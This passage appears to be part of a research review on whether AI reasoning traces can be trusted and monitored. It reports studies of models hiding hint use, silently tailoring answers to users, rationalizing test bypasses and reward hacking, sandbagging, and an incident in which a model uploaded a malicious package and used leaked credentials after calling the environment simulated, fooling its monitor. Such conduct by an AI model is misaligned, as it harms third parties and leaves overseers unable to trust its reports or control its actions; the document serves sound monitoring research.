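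The choice of judge affects the measured rate at least as much. Young scored the same 10,276 cases with a second classifier, which searched for telltale phrases first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The overall rate of acknowledging the hint rose to 82.6%, and the rate for hints that cited a professor rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. The phrase search counted any trace with wording such as "the professor believes". The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, also required the answer to depend on the hint, so it could reject a trace that mentioned the professor but argued for the same answer on other grounds.

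The better rule depends on what the reader wants from the trace. A bare mention helps a monitor looking for signs of trouble, because it shows where to look, but someone who wants to know why the model chose C needs the stricter rule.

Studies also differ in which kinds of hint models leave unmentioned. In Young's data, models most often acknowledged the unauthorised-access hint (79.4%) and least often acknowledged being told of their own earlier answer (35.5%). In Anthropic's data, unauthorised access was one of the hints R1 mentioned least. Neither study is enough to conclude that models are reliably open, or reliably secretive, about breaking rules.

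The rates depend as well on which text the researchers read. In a companion study, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint. Among 10,506 cases where the model followed a misleading hint, the words appeared as follows:

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
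| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

In the most extreme case, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, hint-related words appeared in 93% of the traces and in none of the 819 answers. Someone who sees only the answers would therefore miss most of what a reader of the raw traces could find. But the search terms included ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which long traces are likely to contain by accident, so the 11.8% with no mention anywhere is probably too low.

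### Does leaving something out make a trace unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test confuses incompleteness with unfaithfulness when it counts every unmentioned hint as a failure. A trace has to compress a huge number of the network's parallel operations into a few paragraphs, so it can leave out one influence and still describe the rest accurately.

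They reasoned that if a model omits the hint only because it compresses its reasoning, it should mention the hint in some of its other attempts at the same question. So they sampled 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. With the professor hint and 16 traces, the chance was nearly 90% for Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, but below 50% for two small Llama models. In all three models, extra attempts hardly raised the chance for hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares. In Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, extra attempts raised it for every kind of hint, and most for the professor hint.

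The 90% is less reassuring than it looks. If each trace mentions the hint with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mention in k traces is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1 and k = 16, this comes to about 81%, so a model that leaves the hint out nine times in ten would still do well on this measure, but a monitor usually gets one trace per action. The resampling does show that these models can mention the professor hint, though the smaller ones mostly can't mention the metadata hint.

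Zaman and Srivastava's other experiment is stronger. They took traces that a model had written with the hint in the prompt but that never mentioned it, and gave them back to the model with the hint removed from the question. If such a trace were mere decoration, the model should have been no more likely to choose the hinted answer. They measured the effect as

indirect effect = average of [p(x, c′) − p(x, c)]

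where p is the probability of the hinted answer, x is the question without the hint, c is a trace written without the hint and c′ is a trace written with it. For the professor hint, the effect was reliably different from zero in all three small models on all three sets of questions. The hint had changed the argument, and the argument then helped to change the answer.

This is good evidence that a chain of thought can contribute to a model's answer without mentioning everything that influenced the reasoning. But that doesn't help readers much, because they still see an argument for the hinted answer without learning what biased it, which is close to motivated reasoning.

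The study is also limited because most of its experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and its automated judge was poor at spotting mentions of the hint, with 36% precision and 31% recall. However, two of the analyses gave the same results when the researchers kept only traces with no hint-related words. The researchers also say they don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests may overstate the problem but argue that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous.

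The objection does weaken some of the results above. Some traces that don't mention the hint may be accurate as far as they go, so Anthropic's 25% and 39% and Young's 69.7% don't measure how many traces give a true account. They still measure how often the traces disclosed the hint, and a monitor looking for it in the other traces wouldn't have found it. The objection is weaker against the reward-hacking experiment, where the model often made up reasons for an answer it had learned to choose for reward, so those traces contained false statements as well as omissions.

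### Contradictory answers without any planted hint

Some evidence avoids much of this dispute because it doesn't depend on a planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" in separate conversations. They kept only pairs where one answer has to be yes and the other no.

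When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no, explaining that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered no, arguing that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. Across 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

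Each argument looks orderly by itself. A reader would have to compare the two traces to notice that the model applied a different standard when the names were swapped.

Arcuschin and colleagues generated 10 responses to each question and counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that whole group of questions leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5 points.
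- The version it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

Of 4,834 pairs, 13.49% met all three criteria for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 6.54% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The reasoning models did much better, at 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a disclosure rate of 25% in one study and an unfaithfulness rate of 0.04% in another. The two figures are compatible because the studies counted different cases. Anthropic counted only cases where a hint had changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted all their pairs, including the great majority where the model knew the facts and didn't need a shortcut. A low rate over ordinary questions is weak evidence of how open the model is on the rare occasions when something other than the facts decides its answer.

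The very low rates are also near the limit of what the method can measure. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their final data is still ambiguous, which is enough to account for two pairs out of 4,834 but not for a rate of 13%.

In some of the contradictions, the model might have reasoned honestly both times but from different facts, because rewording a question could change which facts it recalls. About half of the unfaithful pairs, taking the median across models, differed only in the facts used, such as two release dates for the same film. Different recall can't explain another 18%, in which the model used the same facts in both conversations and changed only the argument, as with the river.

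In the same study, six models attempted 215 problems from the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. Here the researchers looked only at correct answers and searched for steps that were plainly illogical but written as if they were sound. One problem asks for which positive integers n there are positive integers a, b and c with

2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ

The correct answer is n = 1 only. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found that n = 1 works and then tried one set of values for n = 2. When these failed, it claimed "careful examination of the constraints" and concluded that no larger n has a solution. The trace contains no such examination, and one failed set of values doesn't rule out the others.

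When the researchers showed Claude this step in a new conversation, it classified the step as an obviously invalid deduction. The stronger models generally recognised their own bad steps this way, so ignorance of the logic probably doesn't explain them. When the researchers reran problems that had produced a shortcut, 65% of the new attempts also contained one, against a baseline of 18.8%. Models with extended thinking took fewer shortcuts than ordinary models from the same developer.

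A mathematician could find the gap in the Putnam answer by reading it closely, but no one could find the problem in the river example from a single trace. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for rejecting bad answers than for certifying good ones.

### Hints that reach the model through a tool

All the hints so far were in the question itself. A coding agent gets most of its information by opening files, running commands and searching, and it would find the list of expected outputs in the date example the same way. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters how a hint reaches the model.

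Researchers gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with a cue about the user's own leanings. The cue was either an explicit summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails or browser history, from which the model had to infer them. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The researchers then checked whether the answer took the side the user would prefer, and whether the reasoning trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer, rather than just mentioning the cue in passing.

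If F is the share of answers that follow the cue, and R is the share of those answers whose trace records the decision, the rate of silent tailoring is

U = F × (1 − R)

If half of the answers follow the cue and 40% of those traces don't record the decision, U is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of all answers.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer the preference. Silent tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool cues on every model. The set included recent models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, so the gap isn't limited to small or old models.

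In some of these cases, the model may have had no influence to disclose. Each question had only two sides, so a model that ignored the cue and took a position for its own reasons would often match the user's view by chance. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem, but didn't eliminate it, by keeping only questions where the model took no firm position without the cue. If models pay less attention to tool results, chance matches would make up more of the apparent tailoring there and widen the gap. Pleasing a user on a political question is also different from copying expected outputs from a file. The finding makes it plausible that agents under-report shortcuts they find through tools, but the percentages aren't a reliable estimate of how often they do so.

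Asking models to disclose more had mixed results. Telling them to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer narrowed the gap in silent tailoring between tool and user cues on seven models, but widened it on four. On the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because silent tailoring increased for cues in the user's message. Telling the models that a monitor would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

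Gema and colleagues also measured how much the trace helped a monitor detect tailoring. GPT-5.6-Luna scored each transcript for signs of it, with and without the trace. The researchers report AUROC, the probability that the monitor gives a higher score to a random transcript with tailoring than to a random one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the trace, the monitor's AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.73. The trace added 0.01 to 0.02 for cues in the user's message, but its effect for cues from tools was not distinguishable from zero. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained 0.020 to 0.027 from the trace in every condition but was less accurate overall.

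Comparable rates for the leading closed models are hard to get without their raw traces. AISI, which has tested such models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

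## Can a model argue itself into a shortcut it was told to avoid?

Most of the misleading traces in the hint experiments left something out. A model can also write down its shortcut and argue that it is acceptable, as the agent in the date example did when it described returning the expected value as the more careful choice. In some experiments, an argument like this led a monitor to approve behaviour it had flagged when it couldn't see the reasoning.

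### What motivated reasoning means in psychology

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes two kinds of goal that affect how people think. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and use the beliefs and methods that seem most appropriate. People with a directional goal want a particular answer and use those most likely to produce it. For example, people who want to believe they will do well academically may recall more of their past successes than their failures.

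Kunda proposed that people try to build a justification that would persuade "a dispassionate observer", and that they give up the conclusion they want if they can't find enough support for it. The bias is in which memories and rules they search for. They don't notice this bias, so they feel objective, even though they might justify the opposite conclusion on another occasion. The finished argument can be hard to fault because each piece of it may be true.

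An experiment with language models fits the idea that people can only believe what they can justify. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small models multiple-choice questions with hints. The models kept their original answers most often on algebra problems and switched to the hinted answer far more often on commonsense questions. It's easier to justify a wrong answer to a commonsense question than to an algebra problem, but the models may also just have been surer of their algebra.

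Kunda also discusses an objection critics raised in the 1970s, that a self-serving conclusion might come from someone's prior beliefs, with no wish involved. For example, a student who has always done well has good reason to expect another success. The objection is at least as serious for language models, since it isn't clear that they wish for anything. But a model's reasoning can be biased towards a conclusion that its training or the earlier text favours, and that bias is enough to mislead a reader.

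### Biased reasoning can come with an accurate trace

Howe and Carroll put the difference in two phrases. Faithfulness is about whether a model "says what it thinks", and motivated reasoning is about whether it "thinks what it wants to think". Either problem can occur without the other, so there are four combinations. These invented examples use the date function again:

| | Accurate trace | Inaccurate trace |
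|---|---|---|
| **Unbiased process** | The agent notices that its code fails on other dates, writes a general parser for that reason, and says so. | The agent recognises a familiar format and picks the right parser, but its trace describes a careful comparison of alternatives that it never made. |
| **Biased process** | The agent gives the test too much weight and the request too little, and its trace sets out exactly that weighing. | The agent copies an expected output that it found in a file, and its trace gives a technical argument for the value without mentioning the file. |

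Mirtaheri and Belkin give a real example of a biased process with an inaccurate trace. A model answered A to a question, then switched to B when a tag in the prompt marked B as correct. A monitor that read the whole trace didn't detect the tag's influence. Mirtaheri and Belkin call any switch to the hinted answer "motivated reasoning" and mostly study traces that don't mention the hint, so in their work the term tends to cover both bias and concealment. Howe and Carroll use it only for the bias.

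The hint test can't catch a biased process whose trace is accurate, because it measures only disclosure.

### Training a model against its later instructions

Howe and Carroll trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to behave in one way and then gave it written principles for doing the opposite. They did this in five settings. In one, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, then instructed it to consider the intent and risks behind each request. The other four settings involved choices between a safe option and a gamble, or between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. For each kind of choice, they trained one model towards each option and then gave it principles that favoured the other.

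Training took ten rounds. In each round, the model wrote 16 responses to every training prompt, each with reasoning followed by an answer. The researchers scored the responses and trained the model towards the best response to each prompt and away from the worst. Fewer than 240 training prompts per setting were enough to change the model's behaviour. At first the model refused to explain how to rob a bank at gunpoint, but after four rounds it gave step-by-step instructions.

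The principles appeared only in the tests, so training never directly rewarded excuses for breaking them. Yet as training went on, the models followed the principles less often and wrote more justifications for ignoring them. In one trace, a model wrote that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry, which would raise awareness and lead to change. Models trained towards caution justified ignoring principles that favoured risk, and models trained towards risk justified ignoring principles that favoured caution, so the content of the principles can't explain the effect by itself.

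To measure the change, Howe and Carroll had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite score each trace from 1 (fully genuine reasoning) to 5 (fully motivated reasoning). They gave it the principles, the user's prompt and the reasoning, along with a list of warning signs such as logical jumps and vague statements. One of the researchers then scored 50 traces from the eighth round of one setting. The two scores matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. In one case, one score was 1 and the other was 5.

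The researchers also split the scores into two groups, 1–2 and 3–5, and calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p(o) − p(e)) / (1 − p(e))

Here p(o) is the share of cases where the two raters agree, and p(e) is the share where they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.802. If each rater had put half of the traces in each group, chance agreement would be 50%, and this kappa would mean that they agreed on about 90% of the traces. This supports the judge's scores, but the check covered only one setting and used one human rater, who was one of the researchers.

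The average score rose steadily over the ten rounds, and the fall in fully genuine reasoning closely tracked the fall in compliance with the principles. However, the judge may have marked some traces down for reaching a forbidden conclusion, regardless of how good the argument was. The test prompt also encouraged after-the-fact justification in the four settings about choices, because the model had to say what it thought the correct response was before going through the principles. When the researchers instead told the models to follow the principles directly, compliance was higher, but motivated reasoning still usually increased with training.

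Howe and Carroll built on *Thought Crime* by Chua, Betley and colleagues (2025), which they describe as the first work to show that training a model on harmful example responses can lead it to downplay dangerous actions in its chain of thought. Chua and colleagues trained their models to imitate a curated set of responses, while Howe and Carroll rewarded a model for responses it wrote itself. Both methods produced biased justifications, so the effect probably isn't limited to one way of training, although both groups deliberately trained their models on bad behaviour.

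### The monitor that did worse after reading the reasoning

Howe and Carroll then tested whether these traces would fool a monitor. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct without the extra training, because companies often use small, cheap models for monitoring. The monitor read the principles, the reasoning and the answer, and decided whether the response kept to the spirit of the principles. They repeated the test without the reasoning and counted the cases in which the monitor correctly flagged a violation but approved the same answer when the reasoning was included. The number of these cases grew over training in every setting.

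In these cases the monitor could have caught the violation from the answer alone, but it accepted the trace's argument for the violation. Someone who reads a trace to understand an odd-looking answer runs the same risk, because a plausible explanation can make a bad answer seem less odd.

A stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, did much better and was misled in at most two of about 60 cases, however long the model had trained. In one of those failures, the model should have chosen the option with the greatest long-term benefit under its principles, but it recommended the immediate reward, suggesting "I may not even need it in a year". Gemini reasoned through the example and still rated it as fully genuine, although a guess about next year is a weak reason to set aside a principle about long-term benefit.

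Developers can't always afford to run the stronger monitor on everything. They could have a small monitor pass suspicious cases to a larger one, but Howe and Carroll point out that a small monitor fooled by the excuse is unlikely to pass the case on.

The number of misleading traces grew as training went on, but the models also broke the principles more often, so the number could have grown even if each trace was no more persuasive than before. The researchers don't report misleading traces as a share of all violations. They also don't report how often the reasoning helped the monitor catch a violation it would otherwise have missed. The result shows that a trace can make a monitor worse on particular cases, but not that monitors do worse overall when they read traces.

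The study was also limited to one small model and ran each experiment once, so it has no error bars. The models could probably have done the tasks without any written reasoning, and harder tasks might leave them less room to rationalize. All of the training data conflicted with the principles, which Howe and Carroll agree is unlikely at a major developer. They ask whether a dataset with 5% bad examples would cause the same problem 5% of the time or have no effect.

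Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company flagged more than 10% of its production training environments during a review that spring. The problems included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the training rewarded misconduct. Still, it shows that real training data can be partly flawed without being wholly opposed to the developer's principles.

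### A much larger model and a much stronger monitor

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The most serious involved Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models at the time. The model was asked to find a secret belonging to a fictional company. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

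Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms checking new packages. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter the firm's live database.

In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. When it noticed bot protection on PyPI's registration page, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". In its next block of reasoning, it recognised that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay. It then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated, and carried on.

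To test whether the model had simply misread the evidence, Anthropic showed each output the model had received to a separate instance of Mythos 5, without the surrounding context. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly reached that conclusion for only about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but something about the context of the run changed how it interpreted them.

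The model's stated belief also affected its behaviour less than the trace suggested. Anthropic replayed the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. The model gave up its original route to the upload only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet.

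Anthropic then ran one of its own monitoring systems on the transcript. The system used Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model than either of Howe and Carroll's monitors. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. With the reasoning visible, the system classified the activity as allowed because of the repeated claim that the environment was simulated.

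This makes the good performance of Howe and Carroll's stronger monitor less reassuring. Gemini read excuses from an 8-billion-parameter model and could check most of them against principles it had been given. Opus 4.8 read the work of a frontier model whose excuse depended on a factual claim about the environment. A monitor may need to be strong relative to the model it reads, and may also need an independent way to check the facts.

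Removing the reasoning wouldn't have helped in every case. In another incident, an unreleased research model broke into an outside system, and Anthropic's monitor caught it. The monitor would probably have missed the break-in if the model hadn't noticed the harm and written about it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) therefore recommends that developers test whether a monitor can resist biased reasoning, even when the traces it reads are legible and faithful.

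The objection from the 1970s also applies to Mythos 5. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suggests that its models may therefore lean towards concluding that they are in one when they are uncertain. That would be an expectation learned from experience, not a preference for a particular outcome. But a fixed expectation doesn't explain how the model's answers changed during the run. Soon after the model committed to the upload, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers to follow-up questions. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, even though the model had continued to encounter signs that the internet was real. Its own earlier statements may have increasingly influenced its interpretation.

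It's less clear whether the trace was unfaithful as well as biased. Anthropic used a tool that turns the model's activations into written descriptions. In 44 of the 234 actions where the reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated, the descriptions contained a sign that the model was treating it as real. The tool can make things up, so Anthropic considers this weak evidence.

Nobody had set out to train Mythos 5 against its instructions, so the incident isn't a replication of Howe and Carroll's experiment. Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause. It did find milder biased reasoning in about 2% to 4% of training episodes across five models, but the rate stayed flat or fell as training went on. Howe and Carroll saw a steady rise when training rewarded only the behaviour that the principles opposed. Together, these results suggest that whether reinforcement learning makes motivated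 reasoning more common depends on what the training rewards.

### Excuses for test bypasses and how to challenge them

Anthropic also sorted the biased reasoning from Mythos 5's training into eight kinds. A classifier flagged episodes in which the model recognised a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion, and then acted against the constraint. Five kinds made up more than 99% of these episodes. Some of the examples come from outside coding, but a coding agent could use any of these excuses to justify bypassing a test.

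| Excuse | Share of flagged episodes | Anthropic's example | What a reader could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests won't check this | 42.1% | The model admits that restarting a program breaks the rules, but says that the grading looks only at the final file. | Does the rule stop applying when nobody checks it? |
| The task is impossible | 18.6% | The model calls a task infeasible, reconsiders, and then declares it impossible. | What did it learn between the two verdicts? |
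| The answer key probably differs | 15.5% | The model settles on 7 as the correct answer but submits 6, because it expects the key to say 6. | Why does the submitted answer differ from the one it worked out? |
| The rules technically allow it | 12.7% | The model decides that a shortcut is within the letter of the rules. | What was the rule meant to prevent? |
| The failure is unrelated | 10.5% | The model can't work out why a test fails and dismisses the failure as a random fault. | Does the test also fail without the model's changes? |

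Some of these excuses fail on a close reading. The trace that settles on 7 and submits 6 contradicts itself, and the trace about restarting the program contains an admission of the violation before the excuse. But a reader can't tell from the trace alone whether the supposedly unrelated failure really is unrelated. A reviewer would have to run the test several times on both the old and new code. If it fails only on the new code, the model's changes are the likely cause.

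Another common excuse is that passing the tests is what the user really wants. *TestJack* lists the message "let me just make the test pass" as possible evidence of intent, along with a series of failed runs followed by a sudden small edit that handles only the tested case. (The "desperate" vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rose during repeated failure.) Neither sign is enough to establish intent, since an honest programmer might write the same message before fixing the code properly.

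A better way to challenge this excuse is to try the code on cases that the visible tests don't cover. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for long coding projects, does this with a second set of tests and measures the difference between the scores:

Δ = s(val) − s(test)

where s(val) is the score on the tests that the agent can see and s(test) is the score on the held-out ones. If an invented program scores 100% on the visible tests and 60% on the others, the gap is 40 percentage points. The visible tests can't have captured everything the user wanted, however reasonable the trace made that sound. *SpecBench* also documents agents that stored the visible tests in lookup tables instead of writing a real implementation, which is the date function's trick on a larger scale.

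AI reviewers can make excuses too. *The Verification Horizon* describes an AI evaluator that checked whether finished code met its specification. When a test failed, the evaluator sometimes argued that the code's different behaviour was acceptable. It also sometimes repaired the code before judging it, or ran the project's existing tests instead of writing its own. A revised prompt that targeted these faults had mixed results. The correlation between the evaluator's rankings and those from an independent test suite rose from 0.490 to 0.564, but the evaluator picked the best program slightly less often (62.4% of tasks, down from 63.9%).

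## Can the answer be settled before the reasoning is written?

If a model's reasoning is biased from the start towards a particular conclusion, the model may be able to state that conclusion long before it has written an argument for it. Premature commitment is high confidence in the final answer before the written steps justify it. Researchers can test for it without judging the argument, by stopping the model partway through its chain of thought and making it answer.

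### Cutting the trace and forcing an answer

For the test, researchers take a finished trace, keep only the first part (for example, the first quarter), and add a marker that ends the reasoning and starts the answer. The model then has to answer from the question and the remaining text. Researchers repeat this with later cutoffs, and often with a cutoff at 0%, where the model has only the question.

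One way to measure confidence at each cut is to sample several answers and count how many match the original final answer. A cheaper way uses the probabilities that the model gives to the next token when it is about to answer. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are:

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

where p(i) is the probability of token i. If the model gives four options 25% each, the entropy is 2 bits. If it gives one option 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. Low entropy means that the model has concentrated on very few ways to begin its answer, whether or not the answer is right.

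The confidences at the different cuts form a curve, which researchers often reduce to one number, the area under it. With straight lines between the cuts, this is

area = Σ (t(k+1) − t(k)) × (c(k) + c(k+1)) / 2

where t(k) is the share of the trace kept at cut k and c(k) is the confidence there, both between 0 and 1. Here are two invented traces:

| Share of trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
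|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual confidence | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.46 |
| Early confidence | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.93 |

The gradual trace's area is 0.25 × (0.15 + 0.30 + 0.55 + 0.85), or about 0.46. Both traces end in full confidence and could be equally calm and orderly, but in the early case the model could probably have given its answer before writing any reasoning.

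### Using early answers to catch shortcuts

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, started from the idea that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than doing the task. Their method, TRACE, cuts the chain of thought short at successive points and forces the model to answer at each one. It records the average reward those answers would earn and takes the area under the resulting curve. TRACE flags a response if this area is larger than the model's average before training, when the researchers assume the model wasn't cheating.

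They planted the loopholes themselves. In one set of mathematics problems, they disguised the correct answer as the problem's ID number. One problem asked how many ways there are to arrange seven books under certain rules. The model described a sensible method and finished with

2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48

The correct answer is 48, but the product on the left is 96. The steps read smoothly, and only a reader who did the multiplication would notice that they don't lead to the answer.

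In another set-up, the scoring program accepted any negative number. The model learned to reason as usual and put a minus sign in front of the result. TRACE detected this because, when forced to answer early, the model already gave negative numbers.

To compare detectors, the researchers used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged traces that really are shortcuts) with recall (the share of shortcuts that the detector flags):

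F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

TRACE scored close to a perfect 1.0 on mathematics for a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to use leaked answers, while a much larger model monitoring the text levelled off near 0.7. On programming problems, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the text monitor stayed below 0.1, even though the prompt had told the model being monitored to admit any use of the leaked solution. The length of the reasoning trace did not distinguish cheating models from honest ones.

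TRACE is slow because it samples repeatedly at every cut. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, used entropy instead, so they needed only one forced answer per step and no scoring program. They tested three kinds of shortcut:

- **Explicit hint.** The prompt said that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a given value, which was the correct one.
- **Implicit hint.** The researchers trained the model on prompts that contained the correct answer without a label, for example as the question's number.
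- **Biased reward.** They trained the model with a scoring program that also accepted wrong answers of a certain type, such as any number divisible by 5.

Zhang and colleagues count a trace as a shortcut if its answer passes with the hint or loophole but fails once they remove it. For hints, they rerun the question without the hint. For biased rewards, they score the same answer with a correct program. This definition doesn't require anyone to interpret the trace, but it misses a model that copies a hint on a problem it could have solved on its own. That model still passes without the hint, so its trace counts as faithful.

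These are the F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with GPT-4o as the text monitor:

| Task and shortcut | Text monitor | TRACE | Entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, explicit hint | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 |
| Mathematics, implicit hint | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Mathematics, biased reward | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Code, explicit hint | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.633 |
| Code, implicit hint | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.748 |
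| Code, biased reward | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.796 |

Both confidence methods did best where training had taught the model to exploit the flaw. With an explicit hint on code, the entropy method beat the text monitor by only 0.006, but by 0.05 and 0.07 in two other small models. Even those scores may not mean much, because if half of the traces in a test are shortcuts, a detector that flags every trace gets an F1 of 0.67.

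The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the text monitor. The researchers used labelled examples to choose the cut-offs for TRACE and the entropy method, but GPT-4o had no such help. Its prompt template has a slot for the response but none for the question, so it probably couldn't see the hint. A monitor that saw the whole prompt might have done better.

Some of the shortcut traces in the study contain errors that a careful reader could find. In one trace with an explicit hint, the model claimed to verify its answer by stating that 17/6 is approximately 3/7, although 17/6 is about 2.83 and 3/7 is about 0.43. In another, with a biased reward, the model had to find the constant term in an algebraic expression. It correctly found two contributions, 1 and 15, and said that adding them gives the answer, but then answered 15, which is divisible by 5, instead of 16.

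One weakness of the entropy method is that it measures only the first token of the answer. Many answers to coding questions start with the same bracket or quotation mark, so the first token can be predictable even when the rest of the answer isn't. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker results on code to its longer answers, which is consistent with this weakness. Entropy also doesn't show which answer is most likely. If a model gave high probability to one answer early on and to a different one later, it would look settled throughout.

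The more obvious alternatives did worse, though. Measuring the probability of the correct answer worked very well for implicit hints, with an AUROC of 0.947 on mathematics. The AUROC fell to 0.100 with a biased reward, because the shortcut then led away from the correct answer. Asking the model how confident it was also failed. In most settings it reported less confidence on shortcut traces, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A simpler explanation is that the prompts asked the model to judge the partial reasoning, which was often poor in shortcut traces.

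### Honest reasoning often settles early too

A detector based on early confidence works only if models don't usually settle on an answer early when they reason honestly, but on easy questions they do. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied this in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). At each point in a trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways: making the model answer early, having Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far, and using a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's activations.

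On MMLU, whose questions mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the reader of the text became accurate only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved together. For R1, the average difference between how fast the probe and the reader improved was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The two benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so even on the hard questions, some of its written reasoning came after it had an answer.

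One MMLU question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe predicted R1's final answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

By contrast, on a question about Python, the probe at first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, R1 identified the question as being about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

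Signs of hesitation were somewhat informative. In traces where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout, about 2% of R1's steps contained backtracking, reconsideration or a sudden realisation, compared with 4.5% in other traces. But the researchers found no consistent relationship between when doubts appeared in R1's reasoning text and when the probe's confidence changed.

Easy recall can't explain all of the early settling. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, left out every trace where the model could answer correctly without reasoning. They still found that the answer typically became stable in one jump, on average nearer the middle of the trace than the end. When this happened depended mostly on the model. Google's gemma-4-26B often settled after 13–23% of its trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

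To check that the later text mattered less, they changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics. The model kept its answer in 95% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers after the jump, and in 61% when they altered 20% of those before it. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the model still had an intact first half to rely on when the later numbers were changed, but only a damaged first half when the earlier ones were. The text after the jump often included doubts and rechecks, which had little or no effect on the answer. This is compatible with the result for R1, since a model can be truly undecided for a while and then keep checking after it has settled on an answer.

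Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, found a similar pattern in nine open models. At each step, they checked whether the model internally favoured the correct answer and whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two matched at 61.9% of steps on average. In the most common mismatch, the internal signal had stopped changing while the model kept writing.

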